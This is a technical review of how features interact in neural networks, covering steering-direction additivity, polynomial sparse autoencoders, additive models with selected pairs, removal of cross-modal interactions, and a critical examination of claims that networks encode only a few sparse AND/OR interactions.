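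Additivity was much worse when the model was steered by adding directions to its activations. The experiment used 16 published steering directions in Llama, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions for 1,024 combinations. Main effects alone left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairwise interactions still left 39%. This suggests that testing one direction at a time is an unreliable way to predict the result of combined steering. But some of the interactions probably come from measuring accuracy, which changes only when the model's top answer changes.

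### Putting interactions into the decoder

Ordinary autoencoders assume that features add up in the activation vector. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, drop this assumption. They argue that an ordinary autoencoder either needs a separate feature for "Starbucks" or has to represent it by "star" plus "coffee", which could also describe a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of features to the decoder:

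x̂ = b + Σ sᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ sᵢsⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ sᵢsⱼsₖcᵢⱼₖ

PolySAE builds the directions for every pair and triple of features from a small set of shared directions, because a separate direction for each would require far too many parameters. This adds only about 3% to the parameters of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small.

Koromilas and colleagues trained 12 pairs of ordinary and polynomial autoencoders (PolySAE) on four language models. When they used single features to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, PolySAE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8% higher on average. This suggests that PolySAE's individual features are more useful, but the comparison doesn't test the product terms directly.

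The reconstruction error is a more direct test. If the activations contained a strong multiplicative part, PolySAE's interaction terms should reduce the error. The error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. Using interactions, PolySAE can describe the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder can without them, so the results don't show that the interactions are in the network.

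Koromilas and colleagues also found that the strength of a pair's product term barely correlated with how often the two features occur together (0.06), while the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features correlated strongly (0.82). The low correlation is good evidence that the product terms don't just record frequency, but the contrast with covariance is less impressive because covariance itself measures joint activity. GPT-4o mini rated how well the interaction matched the combined concept for 70,000 pairs with non-negligible product terms, and 12% of them scored above 0.9.

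In a steering test, PolySAE directions raised the rank of words such as "Keystone" for the feature pair "Canada" and "oil" in 71% of cases. But Koromilas and colleagues steered with the sum of the two single-feature directions and left out the product term, so this result can't show that the learned interactions affect the model's output.

Even a correct product term would describe only how features combine in the activation vector at one layer. Later layers can make features interact even when that vector is exactly additive, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues.

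### Attention heads and paths

Attention is a good place to look for interactions because it multiplies features by design. An attention head, which moves information between positions, gives each pair of positions a score from a query at one and a key at the other. According to the appendix of *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a query feature k and a key feature l add the following term to this score:

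sₖ sₗ (W_Q dₖ) · (W_K dₗ)

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. Because the term is a product of two activations, it is exactly the mixed difference of the two features in the score. We can compute the last factor for every pair from the weights alone. In the plotted example, one pair was much stronger than all the others. The head then applies a softmax to turn its scores into attention weights. This adds further interactions, so a large term doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's answer.

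We can also treat whole attention heads as features. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. Heads in early layers contributed to accuracy largely independently of one another. Interactions mattered more in later layers and were mostly between heads in the same layer. As with steering, some of these interactions may result from using accuracy as the output.

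Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, follow the signal through the whole network. A path starts at one input and passes through one unit in each layer until it reaches the output. Its contribution is

C = (x − x′) ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along the path) dt

with the derivatives taken on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The contributions of all paths add up to the change in output, and those that start at one input add up to its Integrated Gradients score. There can be an enormous number of paths, so Liu and colleagues search for the strongest ones by computing an upper bound for each partial path and extending the most promising first. This worked on a network with about 10²⁸ paths.

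Positive and negative contributions cancelled extensively in a network trained on handwritten digits. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for that digit, because the strong positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 paths to the score nearly cancelled. In a model of the mouse retina, the strongest negative paths became active just as the strongest positive ones peaked.

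Liu and colleagues call such cancellation an interaction, but it can occur in a purely linear network. If an input of 1 reaches the output through two paths with weights of 3 and −3, the output is 0. Removing the second path gives 3, removing the first gives −3, and removing both gives 0. The mixed difference is 0 − 3 − (−3) + 0 = 0, so the paths don't interact. In a nonlinear network, the derivatives along one path can depend on the activity of others, and the paths' contributions then include some of the effect of real interactions. To measure those interactions separately, we would have to remove two paths individually and together.

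### What depends on the dictionary

Like the choice of input units, a dictionary can turn an interaction into a main effect, for instance by having a single feature for "not bad", but here the dictionary's training determines whether this happens. The result can vary widely for the same model. In the story-writing model, the dominant feature's share was 30% under one crosscoder penalty and 92% under another.

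Reconstruction error also limits the results, because we can't measure interactions among features that the dictionary missed. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction changes the network too. In the crosscoder experiments, the full reconstruction recovered over 90% of the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last, so we can learn little about the original model from measurements on the reconstructed last layer. Ma and colleagues avoid this change by keeping the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Their percentages still cover only interactions among the 16 chosen features, whose effects may depend on the part that was kept.

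A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that features combine additively. Ma and colleagues compared six autoencoders at the same point in Gemma-3 1B and measured how often the sum of individual effects predicted the wrong direction of change in the output. Across three behaviours, this error rate had a correlation of −0.11 to −0.01 with reconstruction error, but 0.27 to 0.43 with the variance that main effects left unexplained.

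It helps to repeat a measurement with a second dictionary trained on the same layer, and to report both the reconstruction error and the variance that main effects leave unexplained. If two features interact in one dictionary and a single feature replaces them in the other, the mixed difference is still correct for the first dictionary, but it isn't evidence that the network itself represents them separately.

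## What accuracy is lost when a model may use only low-order interactions

Researchers can also judge how much interactions matter by removing them and measuring how far accuracy falls. They can do this in three ways, which test different things: training a new model that cannot represent high-order interactions, removing the interactions from a trained network's predictions, or training a network with a penalty on interactions.

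In an invented example, three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each −1 or 1. x₁ and x₂ are independent, and x₃ always equals x₁x₂ in the data. The label is x₃, and an unrestricted network has learned to predict it by computing x₁x₂.

- An additive model trained on the same data reaches 100% accuracy by using x₃. This tells us that the task doesn't require interactions, but nothing about how the network solves it.
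- Projecting the network onto its main effects means averaging its output over independent draws of the other features. The average of x₁x₂ is zero, so accuracy falls to 50%. This tells us that the network's correct predictions depend on an interaction.
- Retraining the network with a penalty on interactions could move it from x₁x₂ to x₃ at no cost in accuracy. This tells us that a network can do without the interaction, but the retrained network is no longer the one we wanted to understand.

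### Additive models with selected pairs

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one function per feature. A GA2M, which Yin Lou and colleagues introduced in 2013, also includes functions of selected pairs:

β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For classification, this sum is usually the log-odds. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GA2M, builds each function from many shallow trees. Neural additive models (NAMs) use a small network for each function, and neural basis models (NBMs) save parameters by sharing a set of learned functions among all features.

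The models also differ in how they choose pairs. According to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025), the original GA2M fits the main effects first and then adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes two alternatives. GAMI-Net considers a pair only if it has already selected the main effect of at least one of its features, so it can miss an exclusive-or. NODE-GA2M, the pairwise version of NODE-GAM, uses differentiable trees that can each split on at most two features.

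Sparse interaction additive networks (SIANs) can include interactions among more than two features. As *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025) explains, the method trains an ordinary network, detects its important interactions, and then trains an additive network that contains only those. Selection becomes unavoidable as the number of features grows, because 5,000 features form about 12.5 million pairs. The models in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) handle datasets of this size by learning early in training which features to use and then fixing that choice.

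Even with the right pairs, the functions aren't unique. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

Both sides give the same predictions, but the main effect of x₁ has opposite signs in the two. Purification removes this ambiguity after training, whereas Park and colleagues design the model so that it doesn't arise. Each of their building blocks is a smooth step in one feature, shifted to average zero. A pair's function is a weighted sum of products of these steps, so it also averages to zero over either feature and can't contain a main effect.

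This made the individual functions much more reliable. When Park and colleagues retrained their pairwise models on 10 random samples of California housing data, the models had an instability score of 0.035, compared with 0.071 for NAMs and 0.075 for NBMs. On a synthetic function with known terms, the size of each function their model fitted separated real terms from absent ones perfectly (an AUC of 1), while NAMs scored 0.33, worse than chance. A pairwise term in an unconstrained model can therefore be large without any interaction in the data.

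### Accuracy by order on tabular data

Park and colleagues also compared their model, with and without pairs, against two unrestricted models, XGBoost (boosted trees) and an ordinary deep network. The table shows means and standard deviations over 10 random splits for eight of their nine datasets. The first four rows give prediction error (lower is better), and the others give AUC (higher is better).

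| Dataset (rows, features) | Main effects only | With pairs | XGBoost | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (21,000, 8) | 0.614 ± 0.01 | 0.512 ± 0.01 | 0.452 ± 0.01 | 0.518 ± 0.01 |
| Wine (4,000, 11) | 0.725 ± 0.02 | 0.704 ± 0.02 | 0.635 ± 0.03 | 0.696 ± 0.01 |
| Online news (40,000, 58) | 1.111 ± 0.25 | 1.111 ± 0.25 | 1.122 ± 0.26 | 1.123 ± 0.26 |
| Abalone (4,000, 10) | 2.135 ± 0.09 | 2.087 ± 0.08 | 2.164 ± 0.09 | 2.071 ± 0.10 |
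| FICO credit (10,000, 23) | 0.799 ± 0.007 | 0.800 ± 0.007 | 0.796 ± 0.008 | 0.793 ± 0.008 |
| Customer churn (7,000, 39) | 0.839 ± 0.012 | 0.842 ± 0.012 | 0.846 ± 0.012 | 0.842 ± 0.013 |
| Card fraud (284,000, 30) | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.984 ± 0.006 | 0.983 ± 0.004 | 0.980 ± 0.006 |
| Letter (20,000, 16) | 0.900 ± 0.003 | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 0.997 ± 0.001 | 0.996 ± 0.001 |

Adding pairwise interactions clearly improved performance on California housing and Letter. On the other six datasets, the gain was at most about one standard deviation. The deep network clearly beat the pairwise model only on Letter. There, the pairwise model ranked a random positive example below a random negative one 1.6% of the time, four times as often as the deep network.

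XGBoost's lead on California housing is probably not due mainly to high-order interactions. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026), EBM had an error of 0.4625 on the same dataset, although it models no interactions beyond pairs. The splits were different, but the result suggests that boosted trees suit this dataset. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EBM with only four selected interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost across a collection of regression datasets, so an unrestricted model's accuracy is not an upper limit for restricted models.

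Pairwise interactions aren't always enough for the best accuracy. The Kolmogorov-Arnold paper compares EBM with its own boosting method, MJBoost, which isn't limited to interactions between two features. Over five test folds, MJBoost's error was lower than EBM's by 32% for aircraft wing noise and 24% for the energy efficiency of buildings. It was 2–4% lower on three other datasets and about the same on two. The comparison favours MJBoost because it was developed on these datasets, and the two methods differ in more than their maximum order.

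A synthetic test in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison because it also includes a version of MJBoost limited to pairs. With independent features, even the best pairwise model cannot capture the variance from interactions of order three and above. If errors are measured in standard deviations of the target, the smallest possible error is the square root of the fraction of the target's variance that comes from those interactions.

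| Target | Variance above order two | Smallest possible error with pairs | MJBoost, pairs only | MJBoost, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of a sum of 3 features | 3% | 0.17 | 0.185 | 0.017 |
| Exponential of a sum of 6 features | 10% | 0.32 | 0.327 | 0.053 |
| Sine of a sum of 3 features | 88% | 0.94 | 0.948 | 0.085 |

Almost all of the extra error comes from limiting the model to pairwise interactions. Leaving out even 3% of the variance can matter a lot when the data contain little noise. In the first row, it makes the error 11 times as large.

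In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trained additive networks on 17,379 records of bicycle rentals. Accuracy was 91.6% at order two, 91.8% at order three and 93.0% at order four. These figures come from a single split with 3,476 test records, so each has a standard error of about 0.5 points from chance alone. They also allowed larger groups of connected features as the order rose. A model with all possible pairs reached 92.3%, more than the order-three model with selected interactions, so the choice of interactions mattered at least as much as the step from order two to order three.

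The functions in an additive model can also be quite simple. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) restricts every pairwise function to a lopsided bell shape. On six benchmarks, its models were about as accurate as standard GAMs and approached the accuracy of GA2Ms. CALM, introduced in *Interpretability-by-Design*, replaces pairwise surfaces with separate curves for different conditions. For bicycle rentals, it uses one hour-of-day curve for working days, with commuter peaks, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. Across 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than a GAM, and it matched or beat EBM with pairs on more than half. By default, CALM lets a curve depend on two other features, so its accuracy isn't strictly that of a pairwise model.

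### Local patches and bags of words

Tabular features such as income or age are meaningful on their own, but a single pixel gives almost no information about what a photograph shows. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge tested a different restriction with BagNets, image classifiers that score each small patch separately and average the scores. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for ResNet-50, the network they had modified. BagNets prevent distant parts of the image from interacting but allow any interaction among the 1,089 pixels within a patch, so this comparison shows the effect of limiting the distance of interactions, not their order.

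The equivalent for text is a bag-of-words model, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order. An n-gram model also scores short runs of words such as "not bad", so it can represent interactions between neighbours. In 2016, Armand Joulin and colleagues reported that their fastText classifier labelled 93.8% of Yelp reviews correctly with single words and 95.7% with neighbouring pairs added, matching a deep convolutional network. Sentiment is an easy case, however. Llama's answers to questions about several articles depend much more on high-order interactions than DistilBERT's sentiment scores do (see the section on Walsh spectra).

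A newer approach applies additive models to concepts instead of pixels. Park and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to detect attributes such as "no beard" in photographs of faces, then predicted the person's gender label with an additive model of those attributes. The ResNet can still combine pixels in any way, so good accuracy means only that predicting the label requires little interaction between the concepts.

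### Removing interactions from a trained network

Training restricted models can't tell us what an existing network does. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, instead removed the interactions between text and image from the predictions of trained classifiers. Their method, EMAP, runs the classifier on every combination of N texts and N images, including mismatched ones. The new score for a text and its image is

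(average score of the text over all images) + (average score of the image over all texts) − (average of all scores)

This is the closest approximation to the model's output that adds a text-only score to an image-only score, measured by squared error over all N² text-image combinations. The calculation is functional ANOVA with two features, the whole text and the whole image.

Suppose a classifier scores two texts, each paired with two images. The texts score 5 and 1 with the first image, and 1 and −1 with the second. The mixed difference is 5 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 2, so the text and image interact. EMAP removes this interaction by changing the four scores to 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. If positive scores mean "yes", every answer stays the same.

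Hessel and Lee first checked the method on tasks that require both inputs. A network that had learned whether two vectors, one for each modality, point in similar directions fell from 99.0% accuracy to 53.8%, close to guessing. LXMERT, a transformer for questions about images, also lost a lot:

| Dataset | LXMERT | After EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
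| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

They then tested seven tasks that had not been specially balanced to require both inputs, including predicting the intent of Instagram posts, the sentiment of tweets and the popularity of Reddit posts. In many cases, removing the interactions between text and image lowered accuracy little or not at all, even when a transformer had beaten a linear model. The transformer's advantage must therefore have come mostly from better use of the text or the image separately. Comparing only the two models' accuracy would have suggested that it came from interactions between them.

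EMAP removes only interactions between the text and the image. Words can still interact with each other at any order, and so can parts of the image. The results are also from 2020 models, and the small loss on these tasks may not hold for current multimodal models.

Ferrere and colleagues projected models trained on tabular data onto main effects and pairwise interactions, and found that these often captured most of the variance in the output. This may be partly because their decomposition generally assigns less variance to high-order interactions when features are correlated.

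### Penalising interactions during training

The Walsh regularizer and the crosscoder penalty described earlier both discourage interactions during training. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the journal version of the "representation bottleneck" paper by Deng and colleagues, trains networks to favour or suppress interactions of chosen orders. It reports that networks with mainly low-order interactions generalised better and were more robust, while those with mainly high-order interactions modelled structure better.

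This paper also uses "order" to mean the number of other features present, not the number of features in the interaction. Because the penalty changes what the network learns, better generalisation would suggest that the original network had some unhelpful high-order interactions.

### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

A network may still use high-order interactions even when a restricted model matches its accuracy. In the example with x₃ = x₁x₂, a model can fit the data perfectly by using x₃ alone or by multiplying x₁ and x₂. Many networks are more likely to learn the first solution because of their bias toward low-degree functions, but to confirm that a network has done so, we would have to test it on inputs where x₃ and x₁x₂ differ.

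Correlated features can leave even the direction of an effect undetermined. In Park and colleagues' experiment with faces, one version of the additive model treated "no beard" and "wearing lipstick" as evidence that a person was male. Another version, which they constrained to treat both as evidence that the person was not male, was about as accurate.

Average accuracy also hides errors on rare cases. Suppose two drugs are dangerous only in combination, and one patient in 500 takes both. A model without the interaction could be wrong about all of these patients and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Besides average scores, it helps to compare the models' predictions on individual inputs, especially those where the suspected features occur together.

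### What interactions cost in provable explanations

Interactions also make a model harder to explain. Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient explanation of a prediction. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if keeping their values fixed guarantees the prediction, however the other features vary within an allowed range.

Finding the smallest explanation is easy for a model with only main effects. We calculate how far each feature could push the score towards the other class. We then let features vary, starting with those that could push it least, and stop before their combined push could reach the decision boundary. The features still fixed are the smallest explanation. The number of verification queries grows only linearly with the size of the model.

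With interactions, the harm from releasing one feature depends on which others are free. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest explanation is then as hard in the worst case as it is for unrestricted networks, even when interactions can't exceed a fixed order. Under standard complexity assumptions, the number of queries can grow exponentially. The proof turns a logical formula, an OR of short ANDs, into an additive model with one small function for each AND. Finding the model's smallest explanation then solves a problem about the formula that is already known to be this hard.

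They offer two ways around this. If the features fall into small groups that don't interact with each other, each group can be treated as a single feature, and the method still finds the smallest explanation. Otherwise, a stricter definition takes the worst case of each function separately. Suppose x₂ is free and appears in two functions, whose values are −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The real total is always 1, but the stricter definition adds the two worst values and gets −4. It therefore rejects a valid explanation, and the explanations it accepts can be longer than necessary.

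On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with 13 features, the costs and benefits were mixed:

| Model | Accuracy | Average explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 66.5% | 3.7 features | 4 seconds |
| All pairs, stricter definition | 67.4% | 6.6 features | 26 seconds |
| Selected pairs in small groups | 68.0% | 2.6 features | 40 seconds |

The selected pairs made explanations shorter but slower to find. Higher orders slowed the search further. For bicycle rentals, the average time rose from about 4 minutes at order two to 15 minutes at order three. At order four, only 32% of the test records had a usable explanation within an hour.

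These guarantees cover only small changes, up to 0.1 standard deviations for continuous features. When Refaeli and colleagues let those features vary over their full range in a heart disease dataset, the average explanation under the stricter definition grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

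## Do networks encode only a few interactions?

Restricted models can match a network's accuracy without showing how the network works. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren and colleagues from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University make the bolder claim that a trained network's own output on a given input depends on only a few AND interactions. In "sit down and take it easy", for instance, the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards "calm down", and masking any of them removes the effect.

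The strongest claim is that 10 to 100 dividends reproduce the network's output on every masked version of an input, and that these same dividends recur on other inputs and in other networks trained for the task, where they consistently favour one class. The group concludes that networks encode symbolic concepts.

The full set of dividends reproduces the masked outputs of any function, so the empirical part of the claim is that only a few dividends are large. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that how many are large depends on the baseline as well as the network, and they adjust the baseline values to make the dividends sparser.

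"Large" usually means above 5% of the strongest dividend for that input. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue in the appendix to a later paper, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), that most dividends below this cutoff are really zero. They think a tiny but nonzero dividend is unrealistic because each dividend is calculated by adding and subtracting many outputs.

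But gradual saturation produces such dividends. For example, if the output is 1 − 0.7^m when m of ten words are visible, each extra word adds less than the one before.

| Order | Number of groups | Dividend of each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 45 | −0.09 | −4.05 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.027 | 3.24 |
| 4 to 10 | 848 | at most 0.0081 in size | −1.22 |

The cutoff of 0.015 leaves 175 dividends, which add up to 2.19, while the true output for the full text is 0.97. The number of dividends above a cutoff therefore doesn't measure how well those dividends reproduce the output.

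### The proof

Ren, Gao and colleagues set out to prove that a network of any architecture has few large dividends if three conditions hold. They measure outputs relative to the output on the fully masked input and write ū(m) for the average output when m of the n features are visible.

- **Limited order:** all dividends above some order M are zero, where M is less than n.
- **Monotonicity:** ū(m) never falls as m grows.
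- **Gradual decline:** for any smaller number of visible features m′, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × ū(m). With p = 1, showing half as many features must preserve at least half of the average output.

They defend the order limit by arguing that an AND of 100 features would fail if any one were missing, which looks like overfitting. The other two conditions describe a classifier that still works when objects are partly hidden.

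The proof starts from the averages. A random set of m visible features contains a particular group of k features with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. If A(k) is the sum of all dividends of order k, then

ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m,k)/C(n,k), over orders k from 1 to M.

Monotonicity and gradual decline keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p × ū(1). This restricts the sums A(k), and Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude that these sums grow like n^(p+δ).

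A sum can be small because large dividends cancel. For example, dividends of 100 and −100 for two different pairs have no effect on any of the averages. The proof therefore needs a further quantity, η(k), the absolute value of the sum A(k) divided by the sum of the dividends' absolute values. The number of order-k dividends at or above a cutoff τ is then at most

|A(k)| / (τ · η(k)).

This bound is less informative than it looks. By the definition of η(k), |A(k)|/η(k) is the total absolute size of the order-k dividends. The bound is therefore equivalent to saying that the number of dividends above τ can't exceed their total absolute size divided by τ, which is true of any list of numbers.

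The assumptions only affect how fast the bound grows with n, but that rate also depends on δ, which isn't constant and can be large when dividends of different orders cancel. Suppose a network with ten features outputs 1 if any of the first nine is visible. No dividend has an order above nine, and ū(m) rises from 0.9 with one visible feature to 1 with two or more, so p = 0.16 is enough. All three conditions hold, yet 511 of the 1,023 dividends are nonzero and equally large. The theorem still holds because δ is about 2. So the three conditions alone don't guarantee that a network has few interactions.

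Ren and colleagues list several exceptions themselves:

- random noise in the outputs
- outputs that depend only on the number of visible features, such as a sign that flips with each added feature
- ORs among many features
- periodic functions, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs
- tasks that need every input, such as judging whether a string has an even number of 1s

They say that ORs among many features break the order limit, but the nine-feature example shows that this depends on M. For the last exception, they trained a small network on strings of ten digits and found p between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with about 0.9 to 1.5 in language models.

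### Counts in three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the result on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Each passage had at least 30 words and stopped just before a meaningful word, which the model had to predict. They chose ten content words in each passage and masked them in every combination, which gave 1,024 versions. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Model | Inputs with monotone averages | Dividends above the 5% cutoff | Bound |
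|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 ± 52 | 198 ± 189 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 ± 40 | 293 ± 287 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 ± 26 | 184 ± 125 |

The counts in the table are for inputs with monotone averages. The other inputs had more large dividends (43, 80 and 66 on average), but far fewer than 1,024. Ren and colleagues had already discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the", or where masking all ten words lowered the log-odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. This filtering makes monotone averages more likely, because it removes inputs where the ten words hardly help the prediction.

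These low counts can be explained without symbolic concepts. A model with mostly main effects and pairwise interactions would have similar counts, because ten words form only 55 single words and pairs.

The order limit also excludes very little in this test. Ren and colleagues set M = 9 with ten words, which rules out only one of the 1,023 groups, the one containing all ten words. Even that group sometimes had a large dividend. For OPT-1.3B, an average of 29.06 dividends passed the cutoff with all orders included, and 28.73 without order ten. If both averages cover the same passages, as seems likely, the ten-word dividend passed the cutoff in about a third of them, compared with 18% for LLaMA-7B and 3% for Aquila-7B.

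Every passage had ten masked words, so the results don't show how the count grows with n, which is the subject of the theorem. Later papers from the group can make this seem settled. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of salient interactions grows like n^p, with p between 1.5 and 2, and leaves out δ.

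### AND-OR extraction

Because a long OR needs so many dividends, the group usually extracts ORs as well as ANDs. The method splits each masked output v(S) into two parts:

AND part = v(S)/2 + γ(S)

OR part = v(S)/2 − γ(S)

The first part gives the AND interactions, and the second gives the OR interactions. The method adjusts the free parameters γ(S), one for each masked output, to minimise the sum of absolute values.

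We can see what this does with "not", "bad" and "film". The table shows the ordinary dividends and two of the possible splits.

| Term | Dividends | One split | Another split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| "bad" | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| "not" AND "bad" | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| "not" OR "bad" | – | −1 | −3 |
| "not" AND "bad" AND "film" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 11 | 9 | 9 |

Both splits reproduce all eight masked outputs, and 9 is the smallest possible sum. Only one of them gives "not" a term of its own, which is positive. The criterion provides no basis for choosing between the splits, which helps explain why two extractions from the same BERT model and sentence overlapped so little.

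The extra freedom also makes the result sparser. Ten features have 1,023 possible ANDs and 1,023 possible ORs, but the terms have to match only 1,023 differences between outputs. Some optimal solution always has at most 1,023 nonzero terms, so at least half the terms can be zero even for random outputs. That isn't enough to explain the 50–150 interactions per input that *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical.

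The small shifts that the group uses to absorb noise are a second set of free parameters, and their effect is less obvious. Ren and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs. The counts for the three language models include only ANDs, but they were computed from outputs with these shifts.

An order-five dividend combines 32 outputs, so the shifts could change it by up to 32 × 0.04 = 1.28 times that difference. The method can't erase every dividend this way, because each shift affects many of them. The counts still show that a function with few large dividends lies within 4% of the network's masked outputs. Ren and colleagues also used the shifts when they showed that high-order interactions in language models are close to zero, so their evidence for the order limit depends partly on a procedure that suppresses high orders.

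### Which controls would help

The definition of a dividend doesn't produce sparsity by itself. If the 1,024 masked outputs of a passage were independent random numbers, about two thirds of the ordinary dividends would pass the 5% cutoff, compared with 3–5% in the language models. A useful control would be to shuffle the outputs and rerun the full extraction, which would show how much the shifts and the AND-OR split contribute to the sparsity.

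An untrained network would be a different kind of control, and it might be sparser than a trained one. A purely additive function of ten features has at most ten nonzero dividends, and the untrained tanh network that Hahn and colleagues measured was almost additive. If untrained networks also have few large dividends, sparsity isn't evidence that a network has learned concepts.

Cheng and colleagues include randomly initialised networks in their plots, which comes close to this control. Most interaction strength in these networks was at middle orders, whereas in trained networks it declined with order. However, the plots show the normalised strength at each order rather than the number of interactions above a cutoff. Independent noise in the outputs of a ten-feature model would also produce a peak near the middle, at order six, because there are many groups of six features and each group's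 dividend combines many noisy outputs.

Li and Zhang trained networks on Wi-Fi signal data with some labels replaced at random. They measured whether interactions recurred and had consistent signs, but not whether the number of interactions increased. Neither experiment shows how many dividends would pass the cutoff without meaningful training.

### Do the same interactions recur?

If dividends are concepts, they should also appear on other inputs. Li and Zhang tested this on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, using 8–10 hand-labelled parts such as "front wheel" for each shape. For each class, they listed the 30–100 groups of features whose dividends most often exceeded 10% of the strongest dividend. This list covered more than 60–80% of the strong groups on an average input. With ten features, 100 groups chosen at random would cover about 10%.

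They also compared networks trained for the same task with different starting weights or architectures. Between 50% and 95% of one network's strong groups were also strong in the other, and the share was highest for the strongest dividends. For randomly chosen groups, the share was usually below 5%.

The random baseline is too easy to beat because it draws groups of every size. Suppose each of two networks has 40 strong groups, all among the 55 single features and pairs. Even if each set of 40 were drawn at random from those 55, on average 40/55 = 73% of one network's strong groups would also be strong in the other. A baseline with the same number of groups of each size would show whether the networks share particular interactions or only a tendency toward small groups.

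Li and Zhang's third measure is whether a group's dividend has the same sign across inputs of a class. They take the share of positive or negative cases, whichever is larger. The average share was usually above 0.8. If the signs were random, the share would average close to 0.5 for a group that is strong on many inputs, 0.62 for one strong on ten, and 0.75 for one strong on three.

The label-noise experiment is better evidence. As Li and Zhang randomised more labels, the interactions recurred less across inputs and their signs became less consistent. The architecture and extraction method stayed the same, so the difference must come from what the networks learned. The result covers only one dataset and one small architecture.

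They also built an image dataset with blue birds and red backgrounds, so that colour alone was enough to solve the task. Interactions between patches were relatively weak in networks trained on it. This is another sign that dividends depend on how a network solves a task, though these networks also learned hardly any of the supposed concepts.

Ren and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that strong interactions must recur across inputs, because the network would need an enormous number of patterns if every input had its own. But a network doesn't have to store each interaction separately, since a single saturating sum produces different dividends for every input.

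### Interactions as an account of generalisation

The group also uses interactions to explain why networks do well on new data. They say an interaction generalises if it is about as common on test inputs as on training inputs. Cheng and colleagues propose that generalisable interactions are mostly of low order, while the others cluster at middle orders.

Cheng and colleagues followed image classifiers and a small BERT model through training. While the training and test losses stayed close, the networks' interactions became mainly low-order. Once the gap widened, most of the change was in middle-order interactions. They interpret this as the network learning interactions that don't generalise.

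The evidence is weaker than that interpretation suggests. The change at each order is the absolute difference between the earlier and later strengths, so lost interactions count the same as new ones. A small random change to each masked output would also affect the middle orders most.

To study this question, Li and colleagues deleted some of the parameters of two trained image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, without retraining the networks. The table gives the share of interaction strength that remained after this pruning.

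| Parameters removed | Accuracy | Orders 1–3 kept | Order 4 and above kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14.6% (ResNet-56) or 59.8% (VGG-19) | about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| 39.7% (ResNet-56) or 77.4% (VGG-19) | about 10% | 10% | 1% |

Light pruning therefore removed most of the high-order strength without affecting accuracy. The removed interactions' positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, leaving a net effect of about 4% of their total strength. Accuracy fell when the low-order interactions disappeared.

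Li and colleagues call the loss of low-order interactions the direct cause of the damage, but interactions are calculated from the outputs, so they must change if the outputs collapse. The order in which they disappear is also unsurprising, because high-order dividends are the most sensitive to small changes in the outputs. The experiment does show that the classifiers' accuracy doesn't depend on most of their measured high-order interactions.

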